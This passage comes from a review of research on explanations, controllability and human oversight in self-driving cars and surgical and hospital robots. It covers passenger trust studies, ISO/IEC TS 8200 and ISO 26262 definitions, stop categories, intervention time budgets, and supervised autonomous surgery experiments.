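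However, the events differed between trips, which may explain some of the difference in trust. Participants met a swerving vehicle on the silent trip and an oversized one on the trip with advance explanations. Seven seconds' notice is realistic for a change of route, but not when a child runs into the road.

Explanations that improve understanding do not always increase trust. In *Why Not Explain?*, a study with 101 participants, causal explanations helped people understand driving events but did not directly increase their trust. By contrast, *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports that explanations designed to improve drivers' awareness of the situation led to more accurate assessments of the car and higher trust.

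### Passengers who hear a wrong explanation

For *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues showed 232 people short videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine traffic situations three times, with the same correct driving but a different explanation each time. If the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the explanation could be accurate, give the wrong reason (braking for a cyclist), or give the wrong action and reason (merging right because of a cyclist).

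| Average response | Action and reason correct | Only the reason wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that participants lost confidence in the driving even though it never changed. Whether participants were mistaken to do so depends on where the explanation came from. If it reported what the car's software had detected, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist was evidence that the car might make similar mistakes on later journeys, but if separate software produced the text, the error revealed little about the driving. Passengers cannot tell which is the case, so carmakers have a practical reason to provide explanations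 only if they are faithful.

The size of the effect may not apply to ordinary journeys, because participants saw the same scene with different explanations, which made errors easier to spot. Every version also included an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether an accurate explanation is better than none.

In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave 39 people virtual-reality rides in which the car's perception system made mistakes, such as classifying a van as a bus. The spoken explanations were either specific enough to reveal these mistakes or vague enough to hide them. Passengers became more anxious and felt less safe when specific explanations revealed many errors than when they revealed few. However, vague explanations did not make passengers feel significantly safer than specific ones.

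### When passengers want the car to speak

A more recent experiment, *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), varied how often the car spoke to 41 passengers on virtual-reality rides. On some rides, a voice announced every event immediately. On others, it announced an emergency vehicle immediately, delayed less urgent news while passengers used their phones, and said nothing about events such as a pedestrian crossing in plain view.

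The selective policy reduced passengers' ratings of interruption from 3.7 to 2.1 on a seven-point scale, but they found the selective voice less useful than the talkative one (3.7 compared with 4.5). Their trust in the car's decisions about when to speak was almost identical under the two policies (4.95 and 4.96). The emergency-vehicle message was the same under both policies, yet passengers rated it as slightly more interrupting on the selective rides. Small differences in these ratings may therefore reflect the rest of the ride rather than the message itself.

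Passengers were divided on trust, which the average does not show. The more they already trusted automated vehicles, the higher they rated their trust in the selective policy relative to the talkative one (r = 0.72). Passengers who distrusted automated vehicles tended to want the car to confirm what it had detected. One participant said silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event".

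Research with real vehicles is scarcer. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites a public-road study by Kim and colleagues in which an experimenter stood in for the automation. Participants preferred explanations in risky situations to continuous commentary.

Interviews with passengers of real robotaxis suggest that explanations are only a small part of what builds trust. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), users attributed their trust to uneventful rides, the absence of accidents in the news, government regulation and knowledge of the technology. They trusted the vehicles less in bad weather or on complicated roads. This resembles calibrated trust, because those conditions affect how well the car can drive, but interviews cannot show whether passengers' trust matched the car's actual reliability.

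Explanations may matter more to passengers who cannot see the road. Some of the blind and low-vision people interviewed for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) said that they already trust drivers they cannot see, so a driverless car felt less strange to them. According to the paper, timely explanations and consistent behaviour are critical to keeping their confidence. These passengers would also find it harder to detect the kind of errors that Kaufman and colleagues' participants could see on the screen.

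Patients' views of explainability in robots are harder to find. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from an analysis of 6,514 discussions in health communities on Reddit. About 32% concerned human oversight and 30% safety, but only 9% explainability. The communities include health workers and students as well as patients, and the discussions cover medical AI in general rather than robots specifically. People may mention explainability less because they have never been offered an explanation, so they might still value one.

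### Why the results differ

The results are mixed partly because explanations can persuade people. An explanation gives people another reason to agree with the machine, and they may accept it without checking. This helps them when the machine is more accurate than they are, as GPT-4 was in the radiology trial, and harms them when the machine is wrong. Some of Naiseh and colleagues' participants used explanations only to confirm what they already thought.

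People also skip explanations that take too much effort. Naiseh and colleagues interviewed physicians and pharmacists and found that they ignored explanations that were long, repetitive or irrelevant to the case, or that delayed a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe several proposed remedies, such as requiring users to confirm a decision before the software carries it out. A confirmation step could make a surgeon look again at a milling plan, but during an operation it could also delay an urgent action.

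Timing matters because only an advance explanation gives people a chance to prepare or object. Du and colleagues point out that earlier driving studies fit this pattern, since advance explanations increased trust but an explanation after a takeover request did not.

Prior expertise can increase or reduce the benefit of an explanation. Experts are better able to check an explanation but need it less, which may be why annotated X-rays improved the accuracy of emergency doctors but not of radiologists. Novices have more to gain from a correct explanation but are probably easier to mislead with a wrong one. Driving is unusual because most adults can judge whether a car has described a pedestrian correctly.

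### From screens and simulators to robots

None of these experiments involved a surgical robot. The diagnostic trials most resemble a surgeon's review of a plan, since both involve studying an image without much time pressure and deciding whether to accept a proposal. Jabbour and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to doubt that a heat map would stop a urologist from approving a badly placed needle. The trials provide much weaker evidence about a robot that is already cutting, because the surgeon must then watch the tissue, interpret the explanation and decide whether to intervene within seconds.

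Written cases also omit much of what happens in a hospital. Clinicians can examine the patient and ask a colleague, and they face the consequences of an error. All of this might encourage more checking, though fatigue and a long list of patients might discourage it. Over several months, staff could also learn where a particular robot tends to fail, which a single session cannot reproduce.

The driving studies have similar limits. Their participants knew they could not be hurt, and many were young, with average ages of 21 in Koo and colleagues' experiment, 24 in Kaufman and colleagues' and 26 in Hamid and colleagues'. Passengers in the virtual-reality rides could not take control, so the researchers measured how they felt rather than whether they would have intervened correctly. The order of preferences, such as wanting an explanation before a manoeuvre, may well carry over to real taxis,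 but there is little reason to expect the same effect sizes.

No study described here measured harm to patients or crashes on public roads. Koo and colleagues counted simulated collisions and found no significant difference, but an experiment with 64 people driving for half an hour each would detect only a very large effect. Spitzer and colleagues state that they did not assess harm from incorrect diagnoses.

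Testing whether explanations prevent serious injuries is expensive because such injuries are rare. Suppose a surgical robot's errors seriously injure one patient in 1,000, and explanations halve that rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 operations with explanations and another 47,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Testing reliance would be much cheaper. Researchers could insert faulty plans into a surgical simulator and count how many surgeons reject them, with and without explanations. They could also attach false reasons to good plans to see whether surgeons read the reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a test of the second kind, in which researchers shuffled the reasons for an AI's insulin doses in ten cases without telling the doctors.

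## What controllability means, and how much time control needs

A surgeon who sees at once that a robot's plan is wrong still needs a way to change what the robot is doing, and enough time to use it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification usually known as TS 8200, defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The controller can be an authorised person or another external agent, so both a driver and an independent braking computer qualify.

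Under this definition, the system must show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act on it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Neither condition requires the system to give reasons. ISO/IEC suggest that controllability can be important where a system's techniques do not allow full explainability, and they consider controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight.

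### Observing and changing the state

A bone-milling robot might have states such as waiting, milling, paused and retracted. ISO/IEC recommend that every state be meaningful for the task, last long enough to test, be visible to qualified people and be reachable through defined operations. If the screen shows "paused" while the cutter is still slowing down, the surgeon may reach in too early, so "slowing down" should be a separate state.

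Instructions enter the system through control points, such as the surgeon's pedal, a switch, a software function or a radio receiver. A hospital might let a nurse pause the robot but allow only the surgeon to set the cutting depth.

TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any whose safety is uncertain. A system is out of control if it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or carry out workable instructions, for instance because it has lost its connection. Even a motionless robot is therefore out of control if it has an instrument inside a patient and no longer responds.

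### Transferring control

Control passes from one controller to another when the first releases the control points and the second takes them over. This handover alone does not change what the machine does. For example, a driver who has just taken the wheel has control of the car but has not yet changed its direction.

ISO/IEC count time, space, energy and materials as costs of control, along with side effects. If a surgeon takes over from a milling robot, the patient may spend longer under anaesthetic while the team realigns the robot with the bone. ISO/IEC say a transfer of control should ideally stay within reasonable limits, but the two basic conditions do not include a deadline. A robot that obeyed every instruction a minute late could meet both, so a useful definition of controllability has to include acting in time and at an acceptable cost.

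It may also be unclear whether the driver or the system has control. Engineers at the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center studied this for NHTSA in a safety analysis of systems that keep a car in the centre of its lane. They found that a transfer of control could go wrong if the driver had too little time, the system failed to release control when asked, or the driver was confused about who was responsible. In the worst case, nobody is steering, so one remedy is for the system to keep steering until it has confirmed that the driver has taken over.

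### Three other meanings of the word

In control theory, a system is controllable if some input can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. A linear system follows ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is the state, u is the input, and the matrices A and B describe how the state changes. It is controllable if the matrix [B, AB, …, A<sup>n−1</sup>B] has rank n, the number of state variables. A trolley on a rail has two state variables, position and speed. If a motor pushes it, B = (0, 1) and AB = (1, 0). These vectors point in different directions, so the rank is two and the trolley is controllable. The test does not measure how strong the motor is or whether anyone is operating it, so a trolley can be controllable even if its motor is too weak to stop it before it hits a patient.

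The car safety standard ISO 26262 uses "controllability" to mean people's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. The current edition of the relevant part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is due for revision. The four classes of controllability are C0 (controllable in general), C1 (simply controllable), C2 (normally controllable) and C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). For C2, at least 90% of drivers or other road users should usually be able to avoid harm, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*.

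Engineers combine the controllability class with the severity of the possible injury and how often the situation arises to get an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. This runs from A to D and sets how rigorous the engineering must be. For a potentially fatal hazard in common driving conditions, C1 leads to level B, C2 to C and C3 to D. The Volpe engineers rated an unexpected loss of lane centring at B if the driver was paying attention, but at D if the driver might not be. They assigned C3 to all Level 4 and 5 vehicles because some have no steering wheel or pedals.

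These classes describe a dangerous situation and the people in it, whereas TS 8200 describes the machine. A sudden swerve at motorway speed can still be rated C3 in a car with excellent brakes and steering. A situation is more controllable under ISO 26262 if a pedestrian can easily jump clear, even though this gives no one more control of the car.

In the legal sense, controllability concerns whether someone can halt a system, who may do so, and with what consequences. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes cases in which a stop exists but fails. In one, the person best placed to act lacks permission. In another, a pilot continues an unstable landing although the rules require pilots to abandon the approach and try again. The AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure, but that alone would not prevent either failure.

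### Why a stop button is not enough

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. The examples in the last column come from Universal Robots, which makes robot arms.

| Category | What happens | Use on a Universal Robots arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power is cut at once, and the machine stops without control | A fault, or a breach of a safety limit |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power is cut | Emergency stop |
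| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | Protective stop, with the arm holding its position |

Emergency stops must generally use stop category 0 or 1. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, notes an exception when keeping the power on prevents further hazards and the machine keeps checking that it is standing still.

None of the categories guarantees a safe result for a robot holding a needle in a patient's liver. The liver moves as the patient breathes. If the power goes off and the arm has no brakes, it may sag and drag the needle sideways. If brakes or motors hold the arm rigid, the liver moves against the needle and may tear. Withdrawing the needle could be better, but it could also cause bleeding. The safest response may be to let the needle move with the tissue, but the robot might need power and working software to do that.

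Researchers at Siemens found a similar problem in humanoid factory robots. Safety engineers conventionally assume that a machine is safe without power, but a walking robot falls over when it loses power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the "fail-passive gap". They surrounded a humanoid with conventional safety equipment that could be certified up to the point where it sends the stop command. They could not certify the robot's own response, because its balancing software has to keep working for the stop to be safe.

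A car that stops on a level crossing may be powered and ready for instructions, but it is in the path of a train. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) points out that a minimal risk condition is the least risky state available, which is not necessarily safe. A better design would keep the car off the crossing until there was room on the far side. If a fault occurred while the car was on the rails, it should still try to creep clear before stopping. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes a procedure for autonomous robots that separates withdrawing a robot's authority to act from physically stopping it. For instance, a care robot that lost its authority while lifting a patient might still need to lower the patient before it stopped.

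Safety engineers therefore treat the emergency stop as a backup. In the Siemens experiment, the main protection was a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone crosses it. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, likewise advises employers to reduce medium and higher risks mainly through safe design or safeguards rather than complementary measures such as emergency stops.

### The time budget

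A person can prevent harm only if

T<sub>available</sub> > t<sub>notice</sub> + t<sub>understand</sub> + t<sub>decide</sub> + t<sub>act</sub> + t<sub>machine</sub>

T<sub>available</sub> is the time from the first sign of trouble until harm becomes unavoidable. The first four terms on the right are the times the person needs, and t<sub>machine</sub> is the time the machine takes to respond.

A car at 130 km/h travels 36.1 metres per second, or about 361 metres in ten seconds. If its sensors detect a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead and it can brake at 6 m/s², it needs v²/2a = 109 metres to stop. That leaves 91 metres, or 2.5 seconds, before braking must begin.

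Whether a driver could respond within 2.5 seconds depends on what the response requires. The Volpe report for NHTSA cites a study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, and research suggesting that drivers need around ten seconds to return their attention to the road. Someone can turn the wheel before understanding the traffic, which may help if the car is drifting out of its lane but could be disastrous if a motorcycle is alongside. Measured takeover times vary widely, but a driver who needs ten seconds and then brakes would need the warning about 470 metres before the lorry. Software that detects the lorry and brakes within half a second would stop the car after 127 metres.

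Reducing speed helps twice, because the car covers less ground while the driver reacts and then needs less distance to brake. At 65 km/h the driver in this example would have 9.6 seconds instead of 2.5. The effect also applies to slow machines. *A3P5 NEMESIS Integrated Rover Design for Environmental Reconnaissance and Robotic Sampling* (2026) calculates the clearance that a small rover needs as

d = vT + v²/2a + margin

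At 0.4 m/s, with a 0.3-second delay and braking at 0.5 m/s², the rover needs 43 cm to stop, including a 15 cm margin. Cutting the delay to 0.2 seconds saves 4 cm, while halving the speed saves 18 cm. A hospital could make a similar calculation for its delivery robots before paying for a faster wireless network.

Surgical distances are much smaller. In an example with assumed figures, a tool tip is 2 mm from a blood vessel and moving towards it at 5 mm/s, so it will touch the vessel in 0.4 seconds. The surgeon is attentive and takes 0.3 seconds to notice, 0.3 to understand, 0.2 to decide and 0.2 to press a pedal, and the robot takes 0.1 to stop. The total is 1.1 seconds, during which the tip would travel 5.5 mm.

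Limiting the tool to 1 mm/s near the vessel would give the surgeon two seconds, but only if the vessel stays still. If breathing pushes the vessel towards the tip at 5 mm/s, the 2 mm gap closes in a third of a second even with the slower tool. The right speed limit also depends on the setting. OSHA describes a limit of 250 mm/s for industrial robots while a worker programs them by hand, but a tool at that speed would cross the same gap in eight milliseconds.

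Designers can also reduce the time a person needs to stop the robot. An enabling device, common on industrial robots, allows movement only while the operator holds it. The operator can therefore stop the robot by letting go instead of reaching for a button, but must still notice the problem first.

Designers need to know how often the total time a person needs exceeds the time available. Average times are not enough, because half of all people may be slower than average. Even a hazard that just qualifies as C2 under ISO 26262 could leave one driver in ten unable to avoid harm.

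### Which hazards a person can handle

Comparing the time available with the time needed shows who has to act first. The figures in this table are illustrative, except for the car's speed.

| Hazard | Time available | Time a person needs | Who must act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The motorway ends in 1,500 metres, and the car is doing 130 km/h | About 40 seconds | Ten seconds or more if the driver was reading | The driver, though the car must stop itself if nobody responds |
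| A stationary lorry is 200 metres ahead at the same speed | 2.5 seconds | Ten seconds or more if the driver was reading | The car |
| A tool is 2 mm from a vessel and moving at 5 mm/s | 0.4 seconds | 1.1 seconds | The robot |
| The same tool is moving at 1 mm/s, and the vessel is still | 2 seconds | 1.1 seconds | The surgeon, with little to spare |
| A delivery robot blocks a doorway, and a resuscitation team is 20 seconds away | 20 seconds | Two seconds for a nurse with a brake release; six minutes for a technician in the basement | The nurse |

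*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes a person's capability to intervene, which includes authority, skill and awareness of the situation, from whether intervening is feasible at that moment. The surgeon with 0.4 seconds may be fully capable, but intervening in that time is not feasible. A slower tool might solve this, but more training would not.

With many hazards, the machine must act first and a person must decide afterwards. According to *Physical AI*, a robot needs a safe way to wait if a handover would take longer than the remaining safety margin. A milling robot that can pause safely gives the surgeon minutes to check whether a tracking marker has come loose. But a robot may lose the ability to pause safely before any harm occurs. Ding and colleagues describe earlier work in which a neural network predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely, and intervenes while a safe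 stop is still possible. The prediction is a probability, so it does not give the guarantee that certification would require.

Relying on the machine to handle a hazard also makes safety depend on the machine detecting it. If the car's software doesn't detect the lorry, it will neither brake nor warn the driver. An independent safeguard can help, such as a separate sensor that triggers the brakes or a physical limit on how far a surgical tool can move.

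### Intervenability

People can control a machine without stopping it or taking it over completely. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes requiring interfaces to let people change an automated process temporarily, after which it resumes as before. The idea goes back to a 2017 paper by Schmidt and Herrmann.

Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they require. A driver whose car is parking itself could pause it while children pass (Level 1), take over the steering (Level 2) or tell it to keep further from a tree this time (Level 3). At the higher levels, people experiment with settings, plan changes for a future period or manage side effects across several automated processes. These levels come from a theory of how people plan actions, not from experiments. The higher levels require more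 planning, so they are unlikely to help when a surgical tool is a second away from a blood vessel.

The case for a separate requirement is that an emergency stop can be too drastic. Restarting may be slow and costly, so people avoid the stop button or find ways around the system. Herrmann's example is lorry drivers who switch off automatic emergency braking near motorway entrances, where merging cars trigger it unnecessarily, and sometimes forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the braking for a set time and then restore it. If drivers pressed it at every entrance, the manufacturer would have a reason to change the software permanently.

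However, Herrmann calls intervenability a variant of controllability, and TS 8200 already covers temporary takeovers through its rules on taking and releasing control. Intervenability therefore seems more useful as a detailed design goal within controllability than as a fourth requirement alongside explainability, controllability and oversight. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface, which makes the benefits hard to test.

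Automatic resumption could be dangerous in surgery, because the surgeon's fingers might still be in the way when a milling robot restarted after a preset pause. Machinery standards prohibit automatic restarts after an emergency stop, and Ding and colleagues required an operator to reset their robot by hand. For vehicles, Kröger and Brettin cite an ISO standard that always requires human interaction to leave a minimal risk condition. A timer may suit a lorry's braking assistant, which only returns to monitoring the road, but a robot that cuts should wait until someone confirms it is safe to continue.

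## How people keep control of surgical and hospital robots

To keep control of a surgical robot, the team must be able to stop it and still finish the operation. If the robot cannot continue, the team usually converts, which means finishing with hand-held keyhole instruments or through a larger incision. The changes people can make before then depend on how much of the work the robot does.

### Direct teleoperation

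In direct teleoperation, the surgeon watches a magnified video of the instruments and controls every movement. When the da Vinci's console senses that the surgeon's head is not at the viewer, it disconnects the hand controls, so nobody can move an instrument by brushing against a handle. The surgeon can also press a clutch pedal to disconnect the controls while moving their hands to a more comfortable position.

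Surgeons use the clutch often. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a veterinarian operating on a live pig's gallbladder from an experimental console. The veterinarian reconnected the controls 46 times in 28 minutes of recorded operating, about once every 37 seconds. The instruments must stay still at each reconnection because a sudden jump could tear tissue.

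In the same operation, the console stopped receiving data on the robot's state for 3.7 minutes, until the team restarted the software. The researchers reasonably left this interruption out of their analysis of hand movements, but a patient would have had to wait through it.

If a surgical robot will not restart, the team must withdraw its instruments before continuing the operation without it, and an instrument may be gripping an artery. Da Vinci robots have a backup battery for power cuts and a manual release that opens the instrument's jaws.

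### How often teleoperated robots failed

The best-known safety data on surgical robots are now old. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,624 reports that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In 1,104 cases, the surgical team interrupted the operation to restart the robot, switch to a non-robotic technique or reschedule.

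| Fault | Reports | Team restarted the robot | Team converted | Team rescheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 536 | 43% | 62% | 25% |
| Camera or display problem | 275 | 19% | 53% | 34% |
| Broken piece fell into the patient | 1,557 | Under 1% | 2% | Under 1% |
| Electrical arcing or a damaged instrument cover | 1,111 | Under 1% | 2% | None |

(Some teams took more than one of these actions.)

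Another 1,078 reports, which included 52 injuries and two deaths, described instruments that moved or switched on or off unintentionally. These robots made no decisions of their own, but a surgeon who commands every movement can still lose control through an ordinary malfunction.

The reports are a poor measure of how often such events happen. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of them and only 2% were voluntary, so the record depends heavily on what hospitals told the companies. Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because events are under-reported to the database. A report also does not establish that the robot caused the harm. The death rate per operation was about nine times as high in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery, but operations in the first group are riskier with or without a robot.

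The trends are also hard to interpret. Total reports rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 operations in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, but injuries and deaths stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 from 2007. Robots may have broken down more often, or companies may have started reporting minor faults more diligently.

More recent figures from one hospital programme suggest that the FDA database could miss many conversions, in which surgeons switch from the robot to another technique. *Implementation of a Robotic Surgical Program With the Dexter Robotic Surgery System* covers 59 gallbladder removals between December 2022 and June 2024. Surgeons finished two of them with ordinary keyhole instruments, one after a robotic arm collided because of the patient's anatomy and the other after they discovered a liver tumour. The collision alone gives a conversion rate of 1.7%, while the FDA reports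 imply a rate of about 0.03% for gynaecological, urological and general operations. But a single event could be bad luck, and the team was still introducing the robot.

### Surgery at a distance

A surgeon can control a robot from another city, but commands and video images take time to travel. With a total delay of 200 milliseconds, an instrument moving at 20 mm/s travels 4 mm before the surgeon can see the effect of a command. Surgeons can compensate by moving more slowly or by pausing after each movement, which lengthens the operation.

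In 2001, surgeons in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, with a delay of about 155 milliseconds. Light takes about 60 milliseconds to make the round trip through optical fibre, and equipment such as video encoders accounts for much of the rest. The round trip through a geostationary satellite would take about 480 milliseconds, even without equipment delays. The safe limit depends on the task, but researchers often regard delays under about 200 milliseconds as manageable and those above about 300 as risky.

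A lost connection is worse than a slow one. The robot's own controller must detect that commands have stopped arriving and bring the instruments to a safe state, and then someone beside the patient must take over. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* reports two successful operations on large animals in 2026, and the researchers hope such robots will serve remote communities that lack surgeons. But those communities would also have the fewest people able to take over, which weakens one of the main arguments for remote surgery. The humanoids also needed recalibration several times during surgery, and the team is still working to reduce the delay.

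### Boundaries and shared control

In some operations the surgeon holds the tool and a robotic arm restrains it. With Stryker's Mako robot for knee replacement, the surgeon guides a saw on the end of the arm while a screen shows how much of the bone planned for removal remains. The saw moves freely inside the planned region, but the arm pushes back at the edge. In a simple version of this restraint, the force is F = kx, where x is the distance past the boundary and k is the stiffness. If k is 20 newtons per millimetre, a surgeon who pushes with 10 newtons moves the saw half a millimetre past the boundary.

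The cutting boundary is only as accurate as the tracking. Cameras follow markers on the bone, and the saw should stop if the cameras lose sight of the markers. A knocked marker can be more dangerous than a hidden one, because the cameras still track it and the arm enforces the boundary in the wrong place. To check for this, the surgeon touches a known point on the bone with a tracked pointer and confirms that it appears in the right place on the screen. If the robot fails altogether, the surgeon can finish with an ordinary saw and cutting guides.

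The same kind of boundary could limit learned software. *ArthroCut* (2026) proposes a learned policy for cutting bone in knee replacements. The policy produces "verifiable motion primitives", which are short standard movements that a separate program could check before the saw moves.

In shared control, the person and the robot both influence the movement. One way to combine them is

v = αv<sub>surgeon</sub> + (1 − α)v<sub>robot</sub>

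where v is the tool's velocity and α is the surgeon's share of control, from 0 to 1. If α is 0.5 and the surgeon steers left at 4 mm/s while the robot steers right at 4 mm/s, the tool stands still and the surgeon may think it has jammed. The surgeon therefore needs to see what the robot is trying to do, and needs a pedal or switch that sets α to 1. If the robot's tracking fails, the software should also return full control to the surgeon, with a clear signal that the help has gone.

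Rehabilitation robots share control with the patient. A powered leg brace can apply a torque τ = k(θ<sub>target</sub> − θ), which grows as the knee angle θ falls behind the intended one, so a patient who keeps up gets little help. The therapist watches the leg and sets the speed and the strength of the assistance. Therapist and patient both need a way to stop the brace, and a patient with one hand weakened by a stroke needs the stop button on the other side. The brace should also yield if a muscle spasm pushes against it, and a harness must support the patient if the power fails.

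Another approach is to give the surgeon and the robot different tools. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. In about 70% of them, the robot moved the camera, and in the rest it did jobs such as holding tissue or removing blood. Some systems follow the surgeon's instruments, while others respond to gestures or spoken commands. If the camera moves the wrong way, the surgeon can hold the instruments still and take control of the camera.

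The studies generally found that surgeons had less work, and one reported that tasks took about 25% less time. But all the tests used simulators, artificial models or tissue outside the body. Colan and colleagues excluded 41 of the 96 papers they read in full for not reporting effects on the people involved, so the positive results come from a minority of the research.

### Approving each plan before the robot cuts

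A robot that plans its own cuts can wait for a person to approve each one. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial kidneys made of hydrogel, a water-based material that electrosurgical tools can cut. Before each cut, the robot takes a depth image of the surface, and a neural network estimates where the tumour lies underneath. A human supervisor sees the estimated anatomy and the proposed cut on a screen. If the supervisor rejects the plan, the robot takes a new image and tries again.

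The robot removed all eight tumours in 77 cuts without cutting into any of them. The supervisor rejected about one plan in five, asking for a new one 20 times because the network's estimate clearly differed from what the supervisor could see. In one operation, the supervisor asked for eight new plans to complete nine cuts.

In a second version, the robot took only one image at the start and assumed that the tumour kept its shape. A person supervised these four operations too, but could not ask for new plans from a fresh image. The robot cut into three tumours, and the supervisor halted the other operation because the cutting tool came too close to the suction gripper. The supervisor's ability to stop the robot therefore did not protect three of the four tumours when the robot relied on an outdated image. Kilmer and colleagues did not test the successful version without a person approving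 its plans, so nobody knows how many of the 20 rejected plans would have done harm.

The supervisor can also stop the robot by ending the control program, which triggers a controlled stop within eight milliseconds. An assistant can block outside commands so that the arms hold their position, and can unplug the cutting tool. While cutting, the tool moves at no more than 2 mm/s, so the planned 6 mm margin around the tumour gives the supervisor about three seconds to react. But the narrowest margin in each operation averaged only 2.2 mm, which the tool could cross in 1.1 seconds, leaving an attentive surgeon no extra time to react.

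Supervision on this scale does not yet save labour. The robot took 12 minutes per tumour on average, while a surgeon working by hand took under four and also succeeded every time. The artificial kidneys did not bleed, but with a real kidney the patient could lose blood during the wait for a new plan.

### The SRT-H gallbladder experiment

The SRT-H system moves without waiting for approval of each movement. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight pig gallbladders outside the body that were not in its training data (*SRT-H*, *Science Robotics*). The researchers released the training data as *ImitateCholec*, which contains more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 other pig gallbladders. The operators sometimes put the robot in a bad position on purpose, for instance after a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover.

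The system has an upper and a lower network. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a detailed summary of the paper, the upper network examines the five latest camera images every three seconds. It produces the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, along with a possible correction and a flag that shows whether the correction is needed. If it is, the system sends the correction to the lower network; otherwise, it sends the task. The lower network then generates about two seconds of movement at a time.

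SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders and corrected its own mistakes. A video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes until a new instruction directs it to one. In other videos, the robot misses the gallbladder or overshoots a tube, then tries again. In tests, the upper network chose the right next step 97% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time. The lower figure may matter less than it seems, because the network can issue another correction three seconds later.

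The robot paused for people to do a surgical nurse's work of loading clips and changing tools, so "without human intervention" needs some qualification. In a preliminary comparison, it was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, although its movements were shorter and smoother.

People can correct the robot by voice, with phrases such as "move the left gripper closer to me". Saying this takes about three seconds, so voice correction is better suited to adjusting a misplaced gripper than to handling an emergency. Nobody had to use it in the eight trials, so they provide little evidence of how well it works.

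In the experiment reported in The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025), the robot only clipped and cut two tubes on isolated organs. It did not separate the gallbladder from the liver. The article says the operation took place on "a realistic patient", but although the researchers added red dye to look like blood, the tissue did not bleed or move with breathing, and no animal had to recover afterwards.

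Eight successes are also too few to establish reliability. Even if the true failure rate were 31%, the robot would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Long operations need very reliable steps because if each of 17 steps had an independent 1% chance of failing, about 16% of operations would include a failure.

### Learned control in living animals

The older STAR robot joined pieces of intestine in four live pigs in 2022, but according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, it needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on 849 recordings of a surgeon operating on four live rabbits with hand-held instruments, then let it remove the appendix from four other live rabbits.

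The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to select the phase of the operation for the policy to perform. These key presses were essential to the result because the software meant to recognise the phase from video matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time, about as often as guessing among the four phases would. In earlier simulations, replacing the correct phase with the software's estimate had cut the policy's success rate from 81% to 25%.

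The surgeon could take back control at any moment. The policy could switch on the electric current for cutting only if five conditions held, including a closed jaw and a switch under the operator's control. The system would also abort if an instrument strained more than 5 mm against its entry point in the abdomen. Under the policy, the reading never exceeded 0.84 mm, and the only readings above 5 mm that day came while a person was teleoperating the robot.

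The learned policy completed three of the four operations on rabbits. In the fourth, one arm began in an awkward posture and a safety program stopped it before the policy could act, so the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. This is the strongest result so far for surgery by a learned policy under human supervision, but the policy was in control for only 66 seconds in total.

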